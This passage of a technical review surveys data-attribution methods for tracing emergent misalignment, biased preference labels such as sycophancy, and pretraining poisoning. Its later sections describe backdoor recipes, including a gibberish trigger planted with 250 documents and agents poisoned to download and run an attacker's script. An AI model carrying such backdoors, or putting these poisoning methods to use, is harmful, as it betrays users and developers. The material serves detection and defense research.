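In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025, after models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Emergent misalignment involves no trigger and no fixed phrase in the responses, so a detector such as GradSentry, which did well on attacks with both, has fewer patterns to detect.

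Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients connect the code to the later behavior. They collected harmful responses to questions unrelated to programming and compared the gradients of those responses with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. The insecure code scored higher on average, with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. The Qwen result is too low to be useful for filtering. Even the Mistral result shows only that the scores separate two kinds of code, which a security scanner might also do.

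Retraining is a better test, particularly when there are no good examples to separate from the bad ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some examples of bad advice cause more misalignment than others. They used three datasets of about 6,000 examples each, containing wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education.

Their score reduces the problem of shared wording by using several responses to each question. For each question, they sampled ten responses from the fine-tuned model, had another language model rate each from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned), and subtracted the question's average rating. They used the results to weight the responses' gradients. For example, three responses rated 1, 8 and 9 would get weights of −5, 2 and 3. These weights add up to zero, so any part of the gradient common to all three responses cancels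 out, leaving the difference between the misaligned response and the others.

The table shows the results of retraining OLMo 3 7B without 20% of the career advice. Each experiment was repeated with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order. A response counted as misaligned if its rating was below 3. WildGuard is a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

| Examples removed | Misaligned responses |
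|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential, by EK-FAC | About 40% |
| Rated most harmful by WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least influential, by EK-FAC | Almost 55% |
| Rated least harmful by WildGuard | About 47% |

Influence scores contained information that the harmfulness rating did not, but the practical benefit was small. Removing a fifth of the data lowered misalignment by only five points, because the remaining bad advice was enough to cause most of it. The differences were larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the data. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the least influential tenth.

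Part of this difference may come from how well the model learns the narrow task. After training on the least influential 20% of examples, the model gave bad career advice less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full data. Some low-scoring examples are also only mildly wrong. One recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, whereas a high-scoring example tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to lead research at NASA.

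Another language model rated the examples on qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence, and its ratings correlated moderately with influence. Selecting data by those ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did.

The harmfulness rating was much more competitive on a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC. Removing 20% of the data by either score changed misalignment by a similar amount, with EK-FAC slightly ahead. EK-FAC could do this despite being worse at detecting bad advice because some bad examples affect misalignment more than others. Still, the classifier is a good starting point for a developer with such a mixture, since it can remove nearly all the bad advice without computing gradients.

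Influence scores also transfer less well between models here than in Reddy and colleagues' safety test. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from other models usually worked less well than using OLMo's own. For the career and education advice, some pairs of models had negatively correlated rankings. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

### Tracing a trait to a direction in the activations

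Concept Influence, the method that Kowal and colleagues propose, deals with shared wording by tracing a concept instead of the words of a response. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at one layer and $v$ a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". Apart from the sign convention, the score for a training example $z$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

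This estimates how much training on $z$ changes the strength of the trait on a test input. It takes about as long to compute as an ordinary influence function, because only the first gradient is different.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula to make it faster. Dropping the Hessian and the terms that connect activations to parameters leaves the dot product of $v$ with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. A rougher version, projection difference, compares the activations for the training response with those for the response the model would have written itself:

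$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y_{\text{train}})-a(x,y_{\text{model}})\big].$$

The vector filter drops the second term and measures only how strongly the training example activates the direction, so it no longer estimates influence. If the model already writes such text, the example can score high even though training on it would change little. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The Concept Influence time excludes preparing the inverse Hessian.

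They tested the methods on four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained misaligned opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. They removed data according to each method's scores, retrained Qwen2.5-7B, and had a language model rate how evil its responses were. Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The faster methods did well on the opinions and medical advice, where the bad data resembled the target behavior. On the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, probably because such mistakes don't resemble evil behavior.

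The methods ranked differently on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same score with an evil rating of only 0.8. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions did less well.

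For real conversations, a developer can reasonably try the vector filter first, since it is about 20 times as fast as Concept Influence and did best on the only real dataset tested. Concept Influence is worth the extra computation when the training data has no obvious connection with the bad behavior. Both methods need a direction that represents the trait, so someone has to know which trait to look for. Kowal and colleagues did not compare their method with a harmfulness classifier in these tests, and the influence functions they used did not have Paulo and colleagues' correction for shared wording, so it is hard to know how much of Concept Influence's advantage would remain against a better-chosen score.

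### Traits carried by unrelated text

Subliminal learning is even harder to trace, because the training data contains nothing related to the trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described it in 2025. They gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second copy of the same original model, fine-tuned on those lists, also developed a preference for owls. Neither a harmfulness classifier nor a human reader would find anything to flag in the lists.

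Ranking whole examples may not help much either. If thousands of lists each push the model slightly toward the trait, no single list stands out, which is another form of the group effect. Suppose the trait depends on a few numbers in each of 10,000 lists. Removing the 2,000 highest-ranked lists would leave most of those numbers in the data. Excluding those numbers from the training loss in every list could remove the trait's source and keep nearly all the text, but it would require scores for individual tokens. RepT can produce such scores, and in its test with false statements about silver, it highlighted the wrong chemical symbol within the training sentence. That symbol was an obvious error, but the numbers behind the trait would look like any others in these lists.

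## Finding corrupted and biased preference data in reward modeling

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of the models' answers. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that records which answer an annotator preferred. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which rates an answer with a single number, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If annotators tend to prefer flattery, the reward model learns to reward it and the language model learns to flatter.

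### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952. It gives an answer with reward $r$ a strength of $e^{r}$ and assumes that answer A beats answer B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters, so training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

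Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, and since the derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta .$$

The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the pair's weight. It is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label.

Suppose the model scores the better answer 3 points higher. The weight on the pair's gradient depends on $\Delta$, the score of the answer labeled better minus the score of the other. The weight is about 0.05 if the label is correct ($\Delta = 3$) and about 0.95 if it is flipped ($\Delta = -3$). Flipping the label therefore makes the gradient about 20 times as long. Without a Hessian, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, so it becomes about 400 times as high. Self-influence can therefore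 catch random flips, as long as the model hasn't memorized them.

Pairs of equally good answers cause false alarms. Their $\Delta$ is close to 0, so their weight is about 0.5 whichever answer the annotator chose, and their self-influence is over 100 times that of the correctly labeled pair.

Such pairs also make it hard to measure how many labels are wrong. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) cites an estimate that 20–40% of preference data is noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 4%, 39% and 48% for three public datasets. Labels that were wrong 48% of the time would be barely better than random, so these estimates probably count some honest disagreement as error.

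### Why a consistent bias gets a low weight

Suppose many annotators choose the longer answer regardless of quality, and the reward model learns to add 3 points for length. In one pair, the shorter answer is better by 1 point. The weight is 0.12 if the annotator chose the longer answer ($\Delta = 2$) and 0.88 if the annotator correctly chose the shorter one ($\Delta = -2$). Ranking by weight or self-influence would then flag the correct label and miss the biased one. This is another case of the low-loss penalty, because the biased pairs lower one another's loss.

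The procedure of Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, uses test influence instead:

1. Train the reward model on the data as they are.
2. Build a small validation set whose labels go against the suspected bias. For length bias, use pairs in which the preferred answer is the shorter one.
3. Estimate each training pair's influence on the total loss over this set.
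4. Rank the training pairs, inspect the most harmful ones, and correct their labels.

Take a validation pair in which the shorter answer is better by 1 point. A plain gradient product multiplies the training pair's weight, the validation pair's weight and the match between their directions. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a similar product for a related loss. If the model has only two features, quality and length, and each differs by 1 between the answers, the scores are as follows, with positive scores marking helpful pairs:

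| Preferred answer in the training pair | $\Delta$ | Weight | Direction match | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and worse | 2 | 0.12 | −2 | −0.21 |
| Longer and better | 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Shorter and better | −2 | 0.88 | 2 | 1.55 |

The biased pair still has a low weight, but its influence is now negative, so it ranks as the most harmful of the three.

### Detecting length bias and sycophancy

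Min and colleagues tested this on conversations from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on 15,000 pairs for each bias. To add length bias, they labeled the longer answer as preferred in a random 20% of the pairs. The longer answer was already preferred in about two-thirds of these, so this changed only 6.56% of all labels. The validation set had 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter.

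Sycophancy here means giving a less accurate answer in order to agree with or flatter the user. Two language models rated each answer's sycophancy from 1 to 5. When the preferred answer was less sycophantic than the other, but by less than 1.5 points, the experimenters flipped the label, which changed 4.17% of the labels. The validation set had 171 pairs in which the preferred answer was less sycophantic.

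The influence scores came from DataInf, with each gradient compressed from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Two of the baselines, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbors, measure how far a training pair's activations lie from those of the validation pairs. The confidence baseline gives the same ranking as the weight $1-\sigma(\Delta)$.

| Score | Length, AUROC | Length, AUPRC | Sycophancy, AUROC | Sycophancy, AUPRC |
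|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |

Influence was clearly the best of these, but it would still produce many false alarms. At 80% recall, it wrongly flagged 34% of the unchanged pairs in the length test and 51% in the sycophancy test, which works out to a precision of about 14% and 6%, respectively. At equal false-positive rates, influence also had higher recall than GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro did when judging which answer was more helpful. Both models date from 2024, so a current one might do better.

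The length test lacks an obvious baseline, which is to flag every pair whose preferred answer is longer. This rule would have perfect recall because every changed label favors the longer answer. Its AUROC would be roughly 0.64 to 0.70, depending on how often the longer answer won in the original data. That is worse than influence but better than every other score in the table, and the rule needs no model.

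Some of the false alarms may be real errors that were already in the data. Min and colleagues trained on the original labels, then had four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judge the 100 pairs ranked most harmful for length bias without seeing those labels. The judges disagreed with the original label on 47 pairs and called 15 ties, compared with 13 disagreements and 18 ties among 100 random pairs. With the sycophancy validation set, they disagreed on 55 of the top-ranked pairs and 33 of the random ones. This is the more convincing result because nobody planted these errors.

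Correcting the labels gave less clear results. In the length experiment, flipping the 9.84% of labels ranked most harmful raised accuracy on the short-answer validation pairs from 50% to 64%, but lowered it from 45% to 38% on pairs in which the longer answer was preferred. Across the two sets combined, even the reward model trained on clean labels was right only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Either those reward models were very poor or the published figures contain a mistake.

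The sycophancy figures are more plausible. Flipping 6.26% of the labels raised combined accuracy from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for clean labels. However, part of this gain was measured on the same 171 pairs used to choose which labels to flip, so a fair test would need separate validation pairs.

### Who decides what counts as bias

The validation set largely determines what the method finds. When Min and colleagues used pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, the AUROC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost an exact reversal of the ranking. A developer who believed that annotators undervalued detail could run the same procedure and get a list of pairs that favor short answers. The scores therefore can't be used to determine whether annotators give length too much weight or too little.

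The set can be small, as about 50 pairs were enough for length bias and 100 for sycophancy, but the pairs need to resemble the training data. The AUROC was only 0.620 with 145 short-answer pairs from HelpSteer2, which has more varied prompts and answers from a newer model.

A validation set chosen at random may not help much. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias scored about 8,500 pairs of short summaries by their average influence on 100 random validation pairs. Removing the worst 10% and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They had left out the original posts to save computation, so neither the reward model nor the scores could reflect whether a summary was accurate.

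Comparing a reward model's preferences with those of a panel of people can make the choice of what counts as bias less arbitrary. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as length or jargon, and measures how often models and people disagree. For vague answers and jargon, they disagreed more than half the time. Adding training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses reduced average disagreement by 6.9%, without anyone having to find the biased examples. People still have to choose which features to test, and a panel can share the annotators' bias.

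### Using influence to correct a labeler

Min and colleagues also simulated an expert, Alice, who labels 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both judge answers by a weighted sum of scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but their weights differ. Alice penalizes verbosity, while Bob rewards it. They initially agree on about 73% of Bob's pairs.

The experiment trains a reward model on Bob's labels and computes the influence of each of his pairs on the loss over Alice's pairs. It treats the more harmful half of Bob's pairs as mistakes and fits a linear classifier that separates the two halves by their scores on the four criteria. The classifier's weights become Bob's new weights.

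Averaged over five versions of Bob, agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbors made Bob's labels worse. Alice and Bob were both simulated, and for each answer, they used the same four scores. A real non-expert may not notice that an answer is incorrect, and changing how the scores are weighted wouldn't fix that.

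### An unplanned behavior in OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is an open language model whose developers released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. Its preference training used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which applies a Bradley-Terry loss to the language model and needs no separate reward model. For each prompt, the developers collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the highest-rated answer as the preferred one and chose the rejected answer at random from the rest.

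Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that this training had a harmful side effect. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model almost never complied with harmful test requests. Afterwards, it complied 7.63% of the time if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Without that instruction, it still usually refused. They discovered this by grouping prompts and training pairs that changed the model in similar ways, without deciding beforehand what to look for.

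To trace the behavior, they recorded activations at one layer of the model before DPO. For each of 150 prompts, they subtracted the average activations for a harmless answer from those for a harmful one, then averaged the differences across prompts to get a probe direction. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's and scored the pair by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe direction.

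The probe score only measures whether the pair favors the kind of answer that the model learned to give, so showing that the pair matters requires retraining. Unlike an influence function, the score uses neither the gradient of the loss nor the curvature. It also has no low-loss penalty, because it comes from a model that hasn't yet trained on the pairs.

Xiao and Aranguri changed up to 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs and repeated the DPO training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on 120 test prompts. LESS is a gradient method, and the judge is a language model that compares how toxic the two answers are.

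| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 labels switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by the probe reduced harmful answers by 63%, and switching their labels reduced them by 78%. But switching 30,000 random labels also reduced them by 35%, perhaps because it weakened DPO training overall. Switching labels lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever ranking was used, while removing pairs had no clear effect on accuracy.

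With 3,000 pairs removed, LESS and the toxicity judge both did better than the probe. Removing 12,000 pairs with LESS worked nearly as well as removing 30,000 with the probe. The results for random removal vary by 1.5 points, so small differences between methods may come from the retraining. The probe's clearest advantage is its lower cost, about $30 to rank the whole dataset compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

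The largest reduction, 85%, came from removing every pair with an answer from any of four source models. Xiao and Aranguri chose the four whose preferred answers appeared disproportionately often among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They ranked pairs by their highest similarity to any of the 150 separate directions. The four models supplied the preferred answer in about a quarter of the dataset, so removing their pairs discarded at least three times as much data as filtering 30,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri don't report a comparison with four randomly chosen models, which would have helped.

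In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri call these pairs mislabeled, but this again depends on what one thinks the model should do. In one of their examples, the user asks for a medieval-style insult aimed at someone called Tobi. The preferred answer calls him "dumber than a turnip", and many people would choose that over a refusal.

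The method may not work when a behavior has no concentrated source. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied it to sycophancy, but removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce the behavior. The paper concludes that the cause is spread widely across the data. However, it computed the probe partly from the model after DPO. When Xiao and Aranguri tried this variant, adding the resulting direction to the model's activations produced the harmful behavior less often (19% of the time instead of 29%), so a weaker probe may partly explain the result.

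### Training with noisy labels instead of finding them

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, try to correct the loss without identifying the bad examples. Their method uses feedback on single answers, such as a like or dislike, and assumes that a small part of this feedback is known to be correct. They leave preference pairs for future work.

For each answer, CleanRM estimates the probability $\mu$ that noise turned a positive label into a negative one, and the probability $\nu$ of the reverse. These probabilities differ between answers, since people disagree more about some answers than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes a similar assumption for preference pairs. CleanRM adjusts its estimates until the corrected labels match the clean ones on answers with similar content. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the losses for a positive and a negative label, an answer with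 a positive label gets the loss

$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1-\mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

and the formula for a negative label swaps the roles of $\mu$ and $\nu$, and of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2, $\nu$ is 0.1 and the answer is good. It gets a positive label 80% of the time, with a loss of $(0.9\,\ell_1-0.2\,\ell_0)/0.7$, and a negative one 20% of the time, with a loss of $(0.8\,\ell_0-0.1\,\ell_1)/0.7$. The average is exactly $\ell_1$, the loss for the correct label, provided the values used for $\mu$ and $\nu$ are right.

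Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three datasets with simulated noise, keeping 5% of the training data clean. They measured $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On HelpSteer, CleanRM raised $R^2$ from −0.187 with ordinary training to 0.343, while the best of 20 other noise-handling methods reached 0.291. Using one noise rate for all answers gave 0.100. On the other two datasets, CleanRM beat the best alternative by 0.013 and 0.032. Language models trained with CleanRM's rewards were also safer on three tests.

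None of the 20 alternatives was an influence method, so it is unclear whether CleanRM would do better than relabeling the pairs that influence scores flag. CleanRM suits a developer who just wants a better reward model and can verify 5% of the feedback. Influence scores can work with 50 to 100 trusted pairs. They also produce a list that people can inspect, so they are more useful for finding out what the annotators are getting wrong.

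## Finding a few poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, uses text that developers collect mostly from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page or comment on one, so an attacker can add poisoned text without access to the developer's systems. The developer then has to find it among hundreds of millions of documents.

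### How few documents a backdoor needs

Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. To make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, they built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

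To measure success, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor also began to work at a similar stage of training in each model.

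A smaller experiment showed the same pattern for a backdoor that makes a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later stages of training that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behavior in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The later stages (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning) used only clean data. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address, and the attacker can change that script at any time.

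They compared two ways of writing the poisons. A demonstration is a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the harmful command. A declaration states the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. They also compared two triggers. The rare one is a string of ten unusual characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The ordinary one is any file path containing "anthropic". Poisons made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter agent, after all later training, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

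| Poisons | Rare trigger | Ordinary trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Declarations | 10.5 | 92.7 |

The agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and nothing in their scores on clean tasks indicated a backdoor. The attack also worked better on larger models. Declarations with the ordinary trigger succeeded on 13.1% of prompts with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 51.9% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

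Larger models can retain less of the effect of poisoned text than smaller ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained models on a corpus with a little added text that favored one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

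We also can't conclude that 250 documents are enough to hijack an agent. Hu and colleagues' main experiment used about 500,000 poisons, which made up 0.1% of the tokens. When they used only 2,500, declarations with the rare trigger still worked, but on just 1.4% of prompts and in a single training run. They didn't try the ordinary trigger with so few poisons, but it is much more effective, so it may need far fewer than 500,000.

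### One poison in a million documents

The base-rate problem from the first section is extreme in a pretraining corpus. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens has 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned documents are about one in a million. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for a small dataset, flags 260,000 clean documents. Even if it also finds all 250 poisoned ones, they make up fewer than one in 1,000 of the flagged documents. At 30 seconds per document, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to check them all.

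A developer could delete everything flagged, though, and lose only 0.1% of the corpus. Whether this stops the attack depends on the detector's recall. Since 100 poisoned documents were too few for the gibberish attack, removing 150 of the 250 might be enough to stop it. But if the attacker had planted 2,500, a detector with 90% recall would leave 250, enough for a working backdoor.

The 500,000 declarations, by contrast, would make up about one document in 200 in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. A detector with 90% recall and the same false-positive rate would flag 450,000 of them and about 100,000 clean documents, for a precision of 82%. Such a detector would be hard to build, because the declarations read like ordinary technical writing.

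The search also depends on whether anyone has seen the backdoor work. If someone has, the developer can use the triggered prompt and the model's response as a query to trace the poisons. If nobody has, the developer must screen the whole corpus. Self-influence can miss poisons that share a trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues' search for groups of poisons would require training far too many networks.

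Some attacks are easy to screen for without attribution. Random tokens stay unpredictable however long a model trains. A filter that removes text with very high perplexity should therefore catch most of the gibberish poisons, but it would probably miss the declarations.

### Searching 160 billion tokens by gradient

Pretraining-scale attribution has mostly been used for the first kind of search, where there is a query. The largest test is by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, then searched all of it with a method called TrackStar:

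1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each passage.
2. Divide each entry of the gradient by its typical size. The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, already keeps an estimate of this. Otherwise a few parameters with large gradients would dominate the score.
3. Compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection.
4. Correct for curvature, using a matrix estimated from the compressed gradients. TrackStar mixes in gradients from the queries, so that wording common to all of them, such as "is located in the following country", counts for less.
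5. Scale the result to length 1 and store it in an index.
6. Process the query in the same way and take its dot product with every stored entry.

If $V$ holds the optimizer's estimates of the squared gradient entries, $P$ is the projection and $R$ the curvature matrix, steps 1 to 4 compute

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}},$$

and the score is the cosine similarity between $G(z)$ and $G(z_{\text{query}})$. The index took up 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage, but the developer has to build it only once.

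Chang and colleagues used about 5,400 facts as queries and looked for passages that support them. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. They also measured influence by training the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

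| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without curvature | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar without curvature or scaling to length 1 | 1.5% | 0.04 |

Word search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar found passages that changed the model more. Many of TrackStar's top passages only mentioned the answer or a similar name. The results depend heavily on normalization, as the last row shows. Without it, the method often retrieved long, irrelevant passages, because these tend to have large gradients.

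### Why finding facts is different from finding poisons

These results are weak evidence that TrackStar could find poisons. A search for a fact counted as a success if one supporting passage appeared in the top ten, even if the corpus contained hundreds. A developer removing a backdoor needs to find most of the 250 poisons. The poisons may also have small gradients by the end of training, which would make the direction of those gradients harder to measure. Chang and colleagues suspect a similar problem with very common facts, for which TrackStar retrieved fewer supporting passages.

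In one respect, poisoned documents should be easier to find than the training passages that taught a model a fact. If the trigger is an invented phrase, the model can only have learned its response from the poisoned documents. The passages that state a fact, however, may not be the ones that taught it. For example, a model can predict that someone with a Dutch name speaks Dutch without training on any text about that person.

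Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Under the Influence*. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then removed the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact and trained again. If only the first model had learned it, the removed sentences were probably responsible, so a good attribution method should rank them highly. They searched samples of about 5 million sentences.

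To isolate the construction or fact they were looking for, the researchers scored each sentence by its influence on a correct example minus its influence on a nearly identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". On the largest model, for phrases like "there are few", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the right construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was only 30%, while BM25 reached 100%. For facts, the best figure was 35% on one corpus and 26% on another. K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method.

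A developer who knows the trigger could make a similar pair by scoring the bad response after the same prompt with and without the trigger. But Sindlinger and colleagues used no poisoned documents, and they trained each model only once.

No published study appears to have planted poisons in a pretraining corpus and then tested whether attribution could find them. The successful backdoor tests used much smaller datasets. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, RepT found 250 poisons, the same number used in the gibberish attack, among only 5,000 fine-tuning examples. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) uses a pool of 5,000 with 438 backdoor examples, which is about 9% of the pool and roughly 90,000 times a rate of one in a million.

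Results from small pools can be misleading. Chang and colleagues found that TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when each fact had 300 wrong candidates. It fell to 0.001 when TRAK searched 19.6 million sentences, mostly because of the output it scored and its lack of normalization.

Two other projects have planted documents that could help with a proper test. *DataDignity* (2026) continues a model's pretraining on made-up encyclopedia articles and tests whether attribution can identify the article behind an answer. The articles are harmless, and finding any one valid version counts as success. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of this open language model put 50 synthetic poison conversations into its pretraining corpus, twice each, and released them. Researchers could search for these conversations, but they would first have to check that the model learned the behavior.

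### Scoring tokens instead of documents

In a pretraining corpus, the harmful text may be a small part of a long document. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *IF-Guide* when they tried to trace toxic language. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to find the documents that most influenced toxic responses, removed them and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

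They made two changes to the score. They subtracted the influence on harmless responses, so that common words would stop ranking highly, and they scored every token separately. For token $j$ of document $i$, the score is

$$S_{ij}=(\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_{ij}),$$

where $\bar g_{\text{toxic}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are average gradients of the loss on toxic and harmless responses. IF-Guide then favors documents with many high-scoring tokens and selects those tokens and their immediate neighbors, up to 2% of the corpus.

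An example shows why this may help with poisons. Suppose a poisoned comment takes up 50 of a page's 1,000 tokens. Its tokens score 0.5 on average, the others average 0, and every token's score has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The comment adds 25 to the page's total, but the noise in that total has a standard deviation of about 32, so the page doesn't stand out. Over the comment's 50 tokens alone, the standard deviation is only about 7, so a total of 25 is clearly unusual. But in a corpus of 260 billion tokens divided into stretches of 50, about a million clean stretches would score at least 25 by chance, so the comment still wouldn't stand out.

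IF-Guide reduced toxicity by up to a factor of 10 compared with ordinary training. That reduction doesn't measure how accurately the method finds toxic text, because it also changes the training by penalizing the model for predicting the selected tokens, rather than deleting them. The method also needs about 10,000 examples of the unwanted behavior, which nobody has for an undiscovered backdoor.

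### Computing time and accuracy

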